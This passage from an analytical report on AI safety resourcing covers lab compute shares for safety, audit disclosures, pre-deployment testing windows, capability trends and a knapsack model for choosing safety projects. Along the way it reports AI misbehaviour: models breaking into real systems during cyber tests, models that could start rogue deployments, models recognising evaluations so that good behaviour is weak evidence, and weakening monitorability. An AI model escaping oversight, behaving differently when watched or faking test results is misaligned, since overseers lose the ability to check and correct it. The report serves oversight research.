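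On these assumptions, Anthropic's safety compute costs nearly $600 million a year, or about $11 million for the week it measured. This estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic had only 842,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of Epoch AI's range, and used a third of them for R&D, the annual cost would be $270 million. If it started with 1.7 million, the high end, and doubled that number by July, the annual cost would be about $1.6 billion.

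Even the low figure is comparable to the hundreds of millions of dollars a year that charitable funders give to the whole field. The central estimate of 36,000 chips is well above the 20,600 in OpenAI's promise, so 6% of one lab's R&D compute in 2026 was probably more computing power than 20% of OpenAI's entire stock in 2023.

### What counts as safety research

The share also depends on what a lab counts. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of how a frontier lab might divide its compute:

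| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| R&D with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

If the 4% of compute used for R&D with minimal effect on capabilities is all safety research, the lab could truthfully say that safety gets 4% of its compute. It could also say 6% by counting only R&D in the total (4 ÷ 68), or 8% of all compute by counting the misuse filters as safety. If it added the filters to both safety and R&D, it could say 11% (8 ÷ 72). The example is invented, but it shows why readers should know what each lab counts as safety, and what it includes in the total, before comparing two labs' percentages.

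Projects are also hard to categorize. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but also makes it a better product. A method that lets a weak model supervise a strong one may help people control future systems, but a lab could also use it to train more capable ones.

Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities at all as capability compute, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, lean toward the same definition. They want a definition that governments or labs could use to limit the compute used to improve AI. It has to slow progress when enforced, still work when companies relabel their projects, and be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it.

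Counting everything a lab does as capability work would meet all three requirements, but Westover and Sheffield prefer to exempt some activities, including "narrow safety activities", so that labs can put their remaining compute into safety. They would rather misclassify a harmless project as capability research than a capability project as safety research. They mostly ignore work that uses little compute. If the safety exemption proved too hard to police, they would consider dropping it.

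This is sensible for a limit on capability research, but it is a poor measure of how much safety research a lab does. Suppose a team finds a way to stop a model from faking its test results, and this also makes the model a better programmer. A strict auditor would count that project as capability research, even though a safety planner would gladly fund it. A lab that wanted to report a high safety share would have a reason to favour projects with no practical use, which are not necessarily the ones that reduce risk most.

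### Disclosures that someone checks

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that labs regularly report how they divide their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to check that the chips they can see are doing what the lab claims and that the lab isn't using chips they can't see.

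Dean and Larsen describe how a lab could track and report its compute use. It would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the code or data used, and which person or AI agent started the job. The lab would convert different types of chip into a common unit, and AI systems and staff would together sort the jobs into categories. Every two weeks, it might publish the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as non-capability work. The lab would pick these projects at random, giving those that used more compute a higher chance of selection. This is a clever way to check the categories, because readers could judge whether the largest "safety" projects are in fact safety research.

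Dean and Larsen think a determined cheater could defeat this basic version. They argue that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the audit would be accurate enough to enforce a limit on capability research but not to measure the safety share, since the error could be larger than the 4% that the lab in their example gives to safety research. The random sample of projects might be better evidence about safety research than the total.

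### Counting publications instead

Without such disclosures, people have looked at what the labs publish. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model classify each one by its title. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and rising slightly at Google DeepMind, but had clearly fallen at Anthropic, which has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three.

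Readers soon found problems with this count. It left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety work. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research in the natural sciences, which makes its safety share look smaller. The most serious problem is that labs rarely publish research that makes their frontier models more capable, because publishing it would help competitors.

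Suppose a lab has 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects, and publishes 50 of each. Safety then makes up half of its publications but a tenth of its projects. If the lab later publishes more of its capability research, safety's share of its publications will fall even though its share of projects hasn't changed.

Publications are an even worse guide to compute. A paper that needed a few chips for an afternoon counts the same as one that needed thousands for a month. Finke acknowledges that treating every publication as equal is the main weakness, and suggests weighting publications by their number of authors. That would help estimate researchers' time, but would hardly help estimate compute.

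### How large a share people have asked for

In a 2024 *Science* paper, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. Those budgets cover salaries as well as compute, and ethical use includes work that this report does not count as safety research.

More recently, in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) called for labs to commit 25% of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The share would keep rising beyond that score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and the best models of November 2026 are a few points higher.

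The 25% comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30% of a plant's capital cost. To choose the threshold, ptd starts with an AI-assisted hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026, which did $3 billion to $6 billion of damage, and assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. The 36 points between 169 and 205 are about seven doublings, which would raise the damage to between $440 billion and $880 billion. The cost of the Chernobyl disaster, about $700 billion, falls within that range.

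ptd calls this heavily simplified, and it is. The five-point figure comes from how quickly models have become able to do longer tasks, which is not the same as how much harm they can do. The nuclear comparison is also weak, because a power company buys containment buildings and cooling systems that engineers already know how to build. Much of AI safety is still research, and the cost of a known safeguard tells us little about how much to spend on looking for an unknown one. A commitment tied to a capability level does have a practical advantage, though. A lab may agree more readily to a cost it will bear only if its models become much stronger.

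Both demands are far above what Anthropic reported. If a third of its R&D compute went to safety, its safety researchers would have more than five times as many chips, and at 25% they would have about four times as many. The number of senior researchers would not grow to match. The team could use some of the new compute to scale up experiments it already wants to run, but beyond a certain point it would run short of good research questions.

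A lab could better choose the share by asking what the next thousand chips would achieve in safety research and what it would give up by moving them there. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* attempts this with an economic model. Dean and Larsen would instead limit capability R&D to about a fifth of all compute. A round number such as 25% is much easier for a lab to promise and for outsiders to remember, but OpenAI's case shows that it also needs a definition, a total and a schedule.

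### Which experiments need that many chips

Many safety experiments need little compute. Theory needs almost none, and researchers can study how deception arises by training small models to deceive. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which nine AI agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap they were trying to close. At the rough prices above, Anthropic's safety compute for one week in July would pay for about 600 projects of that size.

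Testing a finished frontier model takes far less compute than training it, because the tester only has to run the model. The test may still need thousands of conversations with the model, or hours of work by an AI agent on each task. For outsiders, the difficult part is often getting access to the model before release.

The experiments that need the most compute change how a frontier model is trained. Suppose researchers want to know whether removing biology papers from the training data makes a model less useful for designing a pathogen. The most direct way is to train the model twice, once with the papers and once without. Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. If "dozens" means 30 to 50, Anthropic's 36,000 safety chips could run one or two at a time. The newest models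 need much more compute than GPT-4, so even a well-supplied safety team can't train one just for an experiment.

Teams therefore usually try a method on smaller models first and hope it works the same way on the large one. This is good enough for some questions, but it is less reliable for behaviour that only appears in very capable models, such as recognising that a conversation is a test. A safety team can also add its experiment to a training run the lab has already planned. This needs few extra chips, but the people in charge of the run have to agree.

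A planner should therefore ask which projects are limited by compute, rather than whether the team as a whole is. More chips would not help a theorist, but they might be all a researcher needs to take a method that works on small models and try it on one ten times larger. The Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas seem to have been limited by compute in this way.

### What researchers outside the labs can get

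Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, which also rent to universities and non-profits.

The main limit for outsiders is money. At $1.80 an hour, eight H100-equivalents cost about $10,500 a month, which a small research group can afford. A thousand cost $1.3 million a month, which few can afford. A group that rents for a month will probably also pay more per hour than OpenAI does. Most of a research grant has to pay for people, but even if Open Philanthropy had spent the whole $40 million of its 2025 call for safety research on chips, it could have rented about 2,500 for a year, roughly 7% of the estimate for Anthropic's safety work.

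Outside researchers can't buy some kinds of access to AI models, however much money they have. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, and study its internal activity or train it further. With a closed model, outsiders can usually only send questions and read the answers, and they have no access to unreleased models unless the lab grants it. Anthropic plans to give its embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, but this will help only a small number of people.

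Outside researchers can therefore do much useful work on small and open-weight models, but experiments on how a frontier lab trains its own models will mostly have to happen inside the lab. This gap may widen if the top labs take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, as Epoch AI expects they may. A university that wants to rent a thousand chips would then be competing with them for the remaining supply.

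## How much time do safety teams have before a model is used?

A safety team with enough people and chips can still finish too late. How much time it has depends on the project, because three deadlines apply at once.

The *deployment window* is the time between when testers can first run a model and when the lab or the public starts using it. Checks on that model have to fit into this window. The *release gap* is the time between one model and its successor. A filter tuned to one model may work badly on the next, so the release gap determines how often a team will have to repeat or repair its work. The *time to automation* is the time left before AI systems do much of AI research themselves. Capability research could then move too fast for people to follow, and a theory of how AI systems form goals would be of little use if it were finished a year after that point.

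### Labs use their models before the public does

A lab's engineers can use a model as soon as it runs. A public launch needs prices, documentation and enough chips to serve millions of customers, but an engineer can get help with code without any of these. Waiting would also slow the lab down, since a better model speeds up work on the next one. In mid-July 2026, only Anthropic's own staff could use its most capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its unreleased models, refers to it as "Model 2".

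The deployment window can therefore end at either internal use or public release, depending on the risk being tested. Suppose a lab finishes training a model on 1 March, its engineers start using it on 8 March, and the public gets it on 10 May. Testers have ten weeks to find out whether a customer could use the model to build a weapon, but only one week to find out whether the model would sabotage the lab's own code.

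That second risk is no longer far-fetched. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the risk of a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concludes that the models could plausibly have started a small one, but couldn't have made it hard to shut down. METR expected the risk to grow within months.

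Testing can cause harm before a model is deployed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. One case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident, and it warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. Some security work therefore has to be ready before deployment begins.

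### How long testers have had

Testers had about six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models, and that some testers had less than a week for o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing.

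OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. This is a fair point about existing tests, because a computer can run thousands overnight. It is less convincing for the discoveries that took two months, which presumably depended on people trying things nobody had written a test for.

METR had about three weeks to test o3, longer than some testers had, and still called its evaluation preliminary. When it tested GPT-5 in summer 2025, it asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions about the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. A checklist saves time, but the evaluator has to trust the lab's answers.

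In 2026 METR began to assess labs at times that didn't depend on a release. Its study of the four labs' internal models covered four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. Any lab could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR staff later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people.

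Reviewing a lab's own safety case also takes weeks. Anthropic gave METR a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, dated 11 February 2026, and a revised version on 3 March. METR published its review on 12 March, when the model was already in public use.

| Who tested or reviewed what | Time |
|---|---|
| Testers of GPT-4, before March 2023 | about six months |
| Some testers of o3, April 2025 | less than a week |
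| METR, o3, April 2025 | about three weeks |
| METR, internal models at four labs, February to March 2026 | four weeks |
| METR, Anthropic's sabotage report, February to March 2026 | 29 days |
| METR, AI speed-up at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | eleven weeks |
| METR, staff embedded at Anthropic, since October 2026 | continuing |

The arrangement in the last row is new. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team the kind of access employees have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*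 (2026) that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope.

An embedded evaluator already has a contract, a login and some idea of whom to ask when a new model arrives. If testers have three weeks and would normally spend one setting up, being embedded gives them three weeks of testing instead of two. But it doesn't oblige the lab to wait, and a lab could host evaluators all year and still release a model after four days of tests. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

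### Better models take longer to test

Trying out a test takes a person about an hour if the test is for a model that can do an hour's work, but much longer if the model can do a week's work. Suppose evaluators write 50 new tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours, and have two people attempt each one to find out how hard it is. The attempts would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, or eight weeks for a team of ten, on top of the time spent inventing the tasks.

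AI systems can't yet take over the work of inventing new evaluations. METR asked models to design some, and the METR staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. As in Apollo Research's tests of Claude 4.6, the model's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave outside tests.

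Testing takes longer when a model often suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. To have a 95% chance of catching the misbehavior at least once, testers need about 300 conversations in which the model doesn't suspect a test (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If only 4% of conversations meet that condition, testers have to run about 7,500 in total, 25 times as many.

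The real position could be better or worse than this. The model may have considered that it was being tested without believing it, and may have behaved as it would have anyway. It may also consider this possibility during ordinary use, in which case tests and real work differ less than they seem to. But the 4% are probably unusual conversations, and a model may suspect a test without writing so in its reasoning. Running more of the same tests doesn't solve these problems, so testers have to build more realistic ones, which is slow.

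Monitoring after release doesn't fully make up for short tests. A common method is to have one AI model read another's actions and written reasoning, and stop the monitored model before it does harm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties this method depends on are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

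### What METR could conclude from a risk report

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 report that, as of July, its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Its reasons were that the models probably weren't hiding strong capabilities, severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if the company was wrong. Anthropic also listed limitations, including that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

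Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their review, which they call relatively lightweight, used only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They found the safeguards and alignment training much less convincing. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

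Limited evidence can't support much more than this. Reviewers can be fairly sure that a model lacks an ability if it keeps failing at tasks that need it and has no reason to fail on purpose. They can't learn much about its intentions from tests that it recognises as tests. Seeing the internal version did help the reviewers assess the safeguards, because examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

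METR (2026), an earlier review with a similar result, examined Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR found problems with a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, including a missing answer that the company had counted as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because some of the best evidence about Opus 4.6 came after the model was released. This included METR's own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a field of research.

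Cotra (2026) gives a more general reason for caution in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*: there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. More testing time helps less when researchers don't agree on what to measure.

### Models change while a project runs

A conclusion that depends on a model's limited abilities no longer holds when the next model is more capable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 came out at most about eleven weeks apart, in the summer and autumn of 2026. The next gap may be longer because Anthropic has delayed the start of its next big training run by at least six weeks.

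METR measures how quickly models improve by their *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the horizon today is H, then after t months it will be

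H × 2^(t/3.6)

At one doubling every 3.6 months, models' time horizon would double five times during an 18-month project, making it 32 times as long. A 27-hour horizon would grow to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The horizon would become about three times as long during a six-month project and about ten times as long during a one-year project.

Suppose a team starts building a monitor now for AI agents that can do three days' work, and finishes in the summer of 2028. By then the agents can do five months' work, and a harmful action may be spread over thousands of innocent-looking steps. The team can keep its results current by repeating its main experiment on each new model. If a new model comes out every two and a half months, that means seven repeats in an 18-month project. At two weeks each, they would take 14 of the project's 78 weeks, or nearly a fifth.

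The factor of 32 is sensitive to the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid part of METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error either way would put the factor between about 23 and 47. The horizons are much less certain. One plausible kind of error would make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour horizon could really be 12 or 62 hours. But if the error is the same for every model, the growth factor stays at 32. The bigger uncertainty is whether the trend will continue. From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was closer to seven months, which would give a factor of only six.

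Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the more basic objection that METR's tasks have answers a computer can check, while real work is messier. Naam compared an extrapolation of METR's trend, this time for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their companies. The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure was also growing much more slowly than the extrapolation.

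A team that works on cyberattacks should plan with METR's trend, because an attempt to break into a computer system either succeeds or fails. A team that wants to know when AI agents could manage a long research project without supervision should give Naam's figures more weight.

### How soon AI might automate AI research

The best evidence on the time to automation comes from the eleven weeks METR spent at Anthropic. Its evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

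The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

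Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers go faster. This is plausible, but Anthropic's public statements have also been less alarming than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

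The number matters because Anthropic has promised to treat a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve through more training compute, which grows at some rate c, and through better methods, which grow at a rate s. If the total rate doubles while compute grows as before, the methods have to improve k times as fast, where

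c + ks = 2(c + s), so k = 2 + c/s

If compute contributed between half as much as methods and as much as methods, k is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's part in it. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the work must go k² times as fast, which is 4 to 9 times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner at this pace, so Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

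Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, and the calculation depends on simple assumptions. Staff are also poor judges of their own speed-up, as METR warned in its review of the February survey. But if the guess is even half right, a capability researcher does a week's work in a day, and a safety team without the same help will fall behind even if it makes no mistakes.

The time this leaves is very uncertain. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites this and thinks it could happen even sooner. Naam's figures suggest a much later date. METR's range of speed-ups, from 1.1 to 2.9, is alone wide enough to allow very different plans. Even without further acceleration,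 progress that would have taken four years at the old pace would take 44 months at the low end of that range and 17 months at the high end.

### Which kinds of work can finish in time

The table below compares lead times with a deployment window of four weeks, a release gap of eleven weeks and a time to automation of 13 months. The four weeks are an assumption based on the testing periods above, and are generous for use inside the lab. The 13 months run to the end of 2027, Todd's date for near-full automation. A planner who finds Naam more convincing would use a longer time to automation, which would mostly change the last two rows.

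Two of the sourced entries come from the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic disclosed three of its four cases on 30 July 2026 and published the full assessment six weeks later, on 9 September. To disclose the first three quickly, it relied on an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts, which missed some transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, which led them to the fourth case. They then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident it reported in August. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that several AISI teams worked on tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and rethinking the tests, which took until about the end of September.

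Estimates of how long each kind of safety work takes are rough. A new monitor needs examples of bad behaviour, some weeks of tuning, and a trial on real traffic to see how often it raises false alarms. Researchers have to get a new training method working on small models first, then wait for a training run that can include it. An interpretability tool has to work on several models before anyone should rely on it. Theoretical work has no natural end date, so two years is only a guess at the minimum.

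| Work | Lead time | Basis | Fits 4-week deployment window? | Fits 11-week release gap? | Fits 13 months to automation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing: run existing tests on a new model | under 1 to 3 weeks | sourced | yes | yes | yes |
| Testing: outside review of a lab's risk report | 29 days | sourced | just misses | yes | yes |
| Security: make a test environment safer | 4 to 9 weeks | sourced | no | yes | yes |
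| Monitoring: investigate an incident | 6 weeks | sourced | no | yes | yes |
| Testing: outside study with deep access | 11 weeks | sourced | no | barely | yes |
| Monitoring: build a new filter or monitor | 1 to 3 months | estimate | no | usually | yes |
| Testing: create a new set of week-long tasks | 3 to 5 months | estimate | no | no | yes |
| Training: get a new method into a released model | 4 to 9 months | estimate | no | no | yes |
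| Interpretability: develop a tool that a lab can rely on | 6 to 24 months | estimate | no | no | perhaps |
| Theory: produce a result that changes how labs build models | 2 years or more | estimate | no | no | no |

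## How should projects be chosen when people, compute and time all run short?

A safety team can rule out every project that would finish too late and still have more projects than it can staff. Those that remain compete for the same senior researchers and chips. Mathematicians call this kind of choice a knapsack problem, after a hiker who can't carry everything and has to decide what to pack.

### Stating the problem

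The team makes four estimates for each candidate project i:

- vᵢ is its value, meaning how much it would reduce risk on average. A project with a 40% chance of working, which would remove 25 points of risk if it worked, has a value of 10.
- sᵢ is the senior time it needs. One senior researcher working full-time for a month is one senior-month.
- cᵢ is the compute it needs, in whatever unit the lab uses.
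- dᵢ is how many months it takes from start to finish.

The team has S senior-months, C units of compute and D months until it needs results. Let xᵢ be 1 if the team does project i and 0 if it doesn't. The best plan is the choice of x's that makes the total value

v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

as large as possible within these limits:

- s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ ≤ S
- c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ C
- xᵢ = 0 for every project with dᵢ > D

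The senior researchers' time and compute that each project needs add up across projects. Projects can run at the same time, so the deadline only rules out those that would take too long by themselves. A point of risk can be any unit, such as one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe, as long as the team uses the same unit for every project.

### An example with five projects

The numbers in this example are invented.

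| Project | Value | Senior-months | Compute units | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 10 | 3 | 20 | 3 months |
| Release evaluation | 8 | 4 | 10 | 2 months |
| Training experiments | 12 | 4 | 70 | 5 months |
| Incident investigation | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 month |
| Full mechanistic understanding | 20 | 6 | 40 | 24 months |

Full mechanistic understanding, a detailed account of how a model produces its behaviour, is the most valuable project. A team that needs results in six months can't finish it. What the team should do instead depends on its other limits:

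| Senior-months | Compute units | Best plan | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | monitoring, evaluation, training experiments | 30 |
| 12 | 60 | monitoring, evaluation, investigation | 24 |
| 9 | 100 | monitoring, training experiments, investigation | 28 |

When the team loses compute, it drops the training experiments, which need 70 units. When it loses senior time instead, it keeps those experiments and drops the evaluation, which yields only 2 points per senior-month, while the other short projects yield at least 3. A team that always drops the least important project will choose wrongly in one of these cases, because the right project to drop depends on which resource is scarce.

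Ranking projects by value per unit of a scarce resource can miss the best plan. With 12 senior-months and 100 units of compute, a team that ranks by value per senior-month picks monitoring, training experiments and investigation, which are worth 28 in total but leave too little senior time for the evaluation. A team that ranks by value per unit of compute picks investigation, evaluation and monitoring, worth 24. With five projects, a planner can check all 32 combinations. Thirty projects have more than a billion combinations, but ordinary optimisation software can usually handle a problem of that size.

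The planner should also draw up a calendar. Two senior researchers supply 12 senior-months in half a year, and the best plan needs only 11. But the evaluation occupies both for two months, and the training experiments run for five of the six months, so the two projects overlap for at least a month. The plan works only if juniors can keep the experiments going while they overlap.

### What one more unit is worth

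A resource's *shadow price* is how much one more unit of it would improve the best plan. In an example from Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022), raising a limit from 5 to 6 raises the best result from 8 to 10, so the shadow price is 2.

Shadow prices help a team decide what to ask for. If one more senior-month would add 3 points and ten more units of compute would add 1, the team should ask for the senior-month first, unless it costs more than three times as much as the compute.

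In the six-month example with 12 senior-months and 100 units of compute, both shadow prices are zero. Running all four short projects would take 13 senior-months and 105 units. Adding one senior-month gains nothing because the team is still five units short, and adding five units gains nothing because the team is still one senior-month short. Adding both gains 6 points.

If one executive approves hiring and another approves compute, a lab could easily turn down a useful combination of the two. Each executive might ask what the team would achieve with a little more of one resource alone, correctly conclude that it would achieve nothing extra, and refuse. The team should therefore request both resources together and say what the combination would add.

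A little more senior time or compute adds no value here because the projects are all-or-nothing. If the team could do part of a project and get the same share of its value, the best plan would include 79% of the evaluation, 96% of the training experiments and all of the other two short projects, for a total of 33.8 points. A little more senior time would then add about 1.8 points per month, and a little more compute about 0.07 points per unit. Some projects can be divided this way, such as running a set of tests, but a partly built security system may not keep attackers out.

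When projects are all-or-nothing, planners can consider the value of larger purchases. With 12 senior-months and only 60 units of compute, adding 24 units would gain nothing, but adding 40 would let the training experiments replace the investigation and gain 6 points, an average of 0.15 points per unit. Kim and Cho (1988), in *A shadow price in integer programming for management decision*, proposed a price for such problems that doesn't depend on tiny changes. Mukherjee and Chatterjee (2003), in *The Marginal Unit Shadow Price*, considered resources that come only in fixed steps, such as a senior researcher who will join for six months or not at all.

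### Changing one estimate

The investigation is the least valuable project, but its value of 6 might be too low. If it is really 9, the best plan with 12 senior-months and 100 units replaces the evaluation with the investigation and is worth 31. The training experiments' value, by contrast, could fall from 12 to 7 without changing the plan.

Estimates of the resources each project needs can matter just as much. The best plan uses exactly 100 units of compute, so if the training experiments need 71 units instead of 70, the team can't finish all three projects. If it finds this out in the fourth month, it may already have used most of its senior time. A planner who expects surprises might prefer the plan worth 28 points, which leaves five units of compute and three senior-months spare.

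### When a long project earns a place

The deadline may itself be a guess. Suppose the team thinks there is a probability p that it will have 24 months, and the other projects keep their value either way. Mechanistic understanding is then worth 20p on average. If the whole project has to come out of the 12 senior-months and 100 units, it leaves room for monitoring and investigation, which are worth 16 together. The long project earns a place if

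16 + 20p > 30

or if p is more than 70%. With only 60 units of compute the threshold falls to 50%, because the training experiments no longer fit anyway. With 9 senior-months and 100 units it rises to 90%.

The threshold also depends on how much of the project's work the team counts. If the work is spread evenly, only a quarter of it falls in the first six months, and the team could still do evaluation, training experiments and investigation, worth 26. The threshold would then be 20%. But this calculation leaves out the remaining 4.5 senior-months and 30 units, which will have to come out of later budgets. It is a better argument for starting the project and reconsidering it every six months than for committing to all of it now.

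*Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes a similar calculation for books, which Ord thinks need about five years to have a real impact. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A planner who agrees would give the 24-month project more than an 80% chance of finishing in time, and should include it. A planner who expects AI to do nearly all of a lab's research by the end of 2027 should leave it out. Two sensible people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still choose different plans.

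An unfinished project may also be worth something. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post, argues that future AI researchers could take up half-finished theories, and that without them people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. Some commenters objected that theory takes time away from work on existing systems, that the theory may be wrong, and that labs might never give AI researchers the compute to pursue it. One commenter guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. On that guess, an unfinished mechanistic project would be worth 2 points, which lowers the 70% threshold only to 67%. If it were worth 5 points, the threshold would be 60%.

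### Work now or prepare for later

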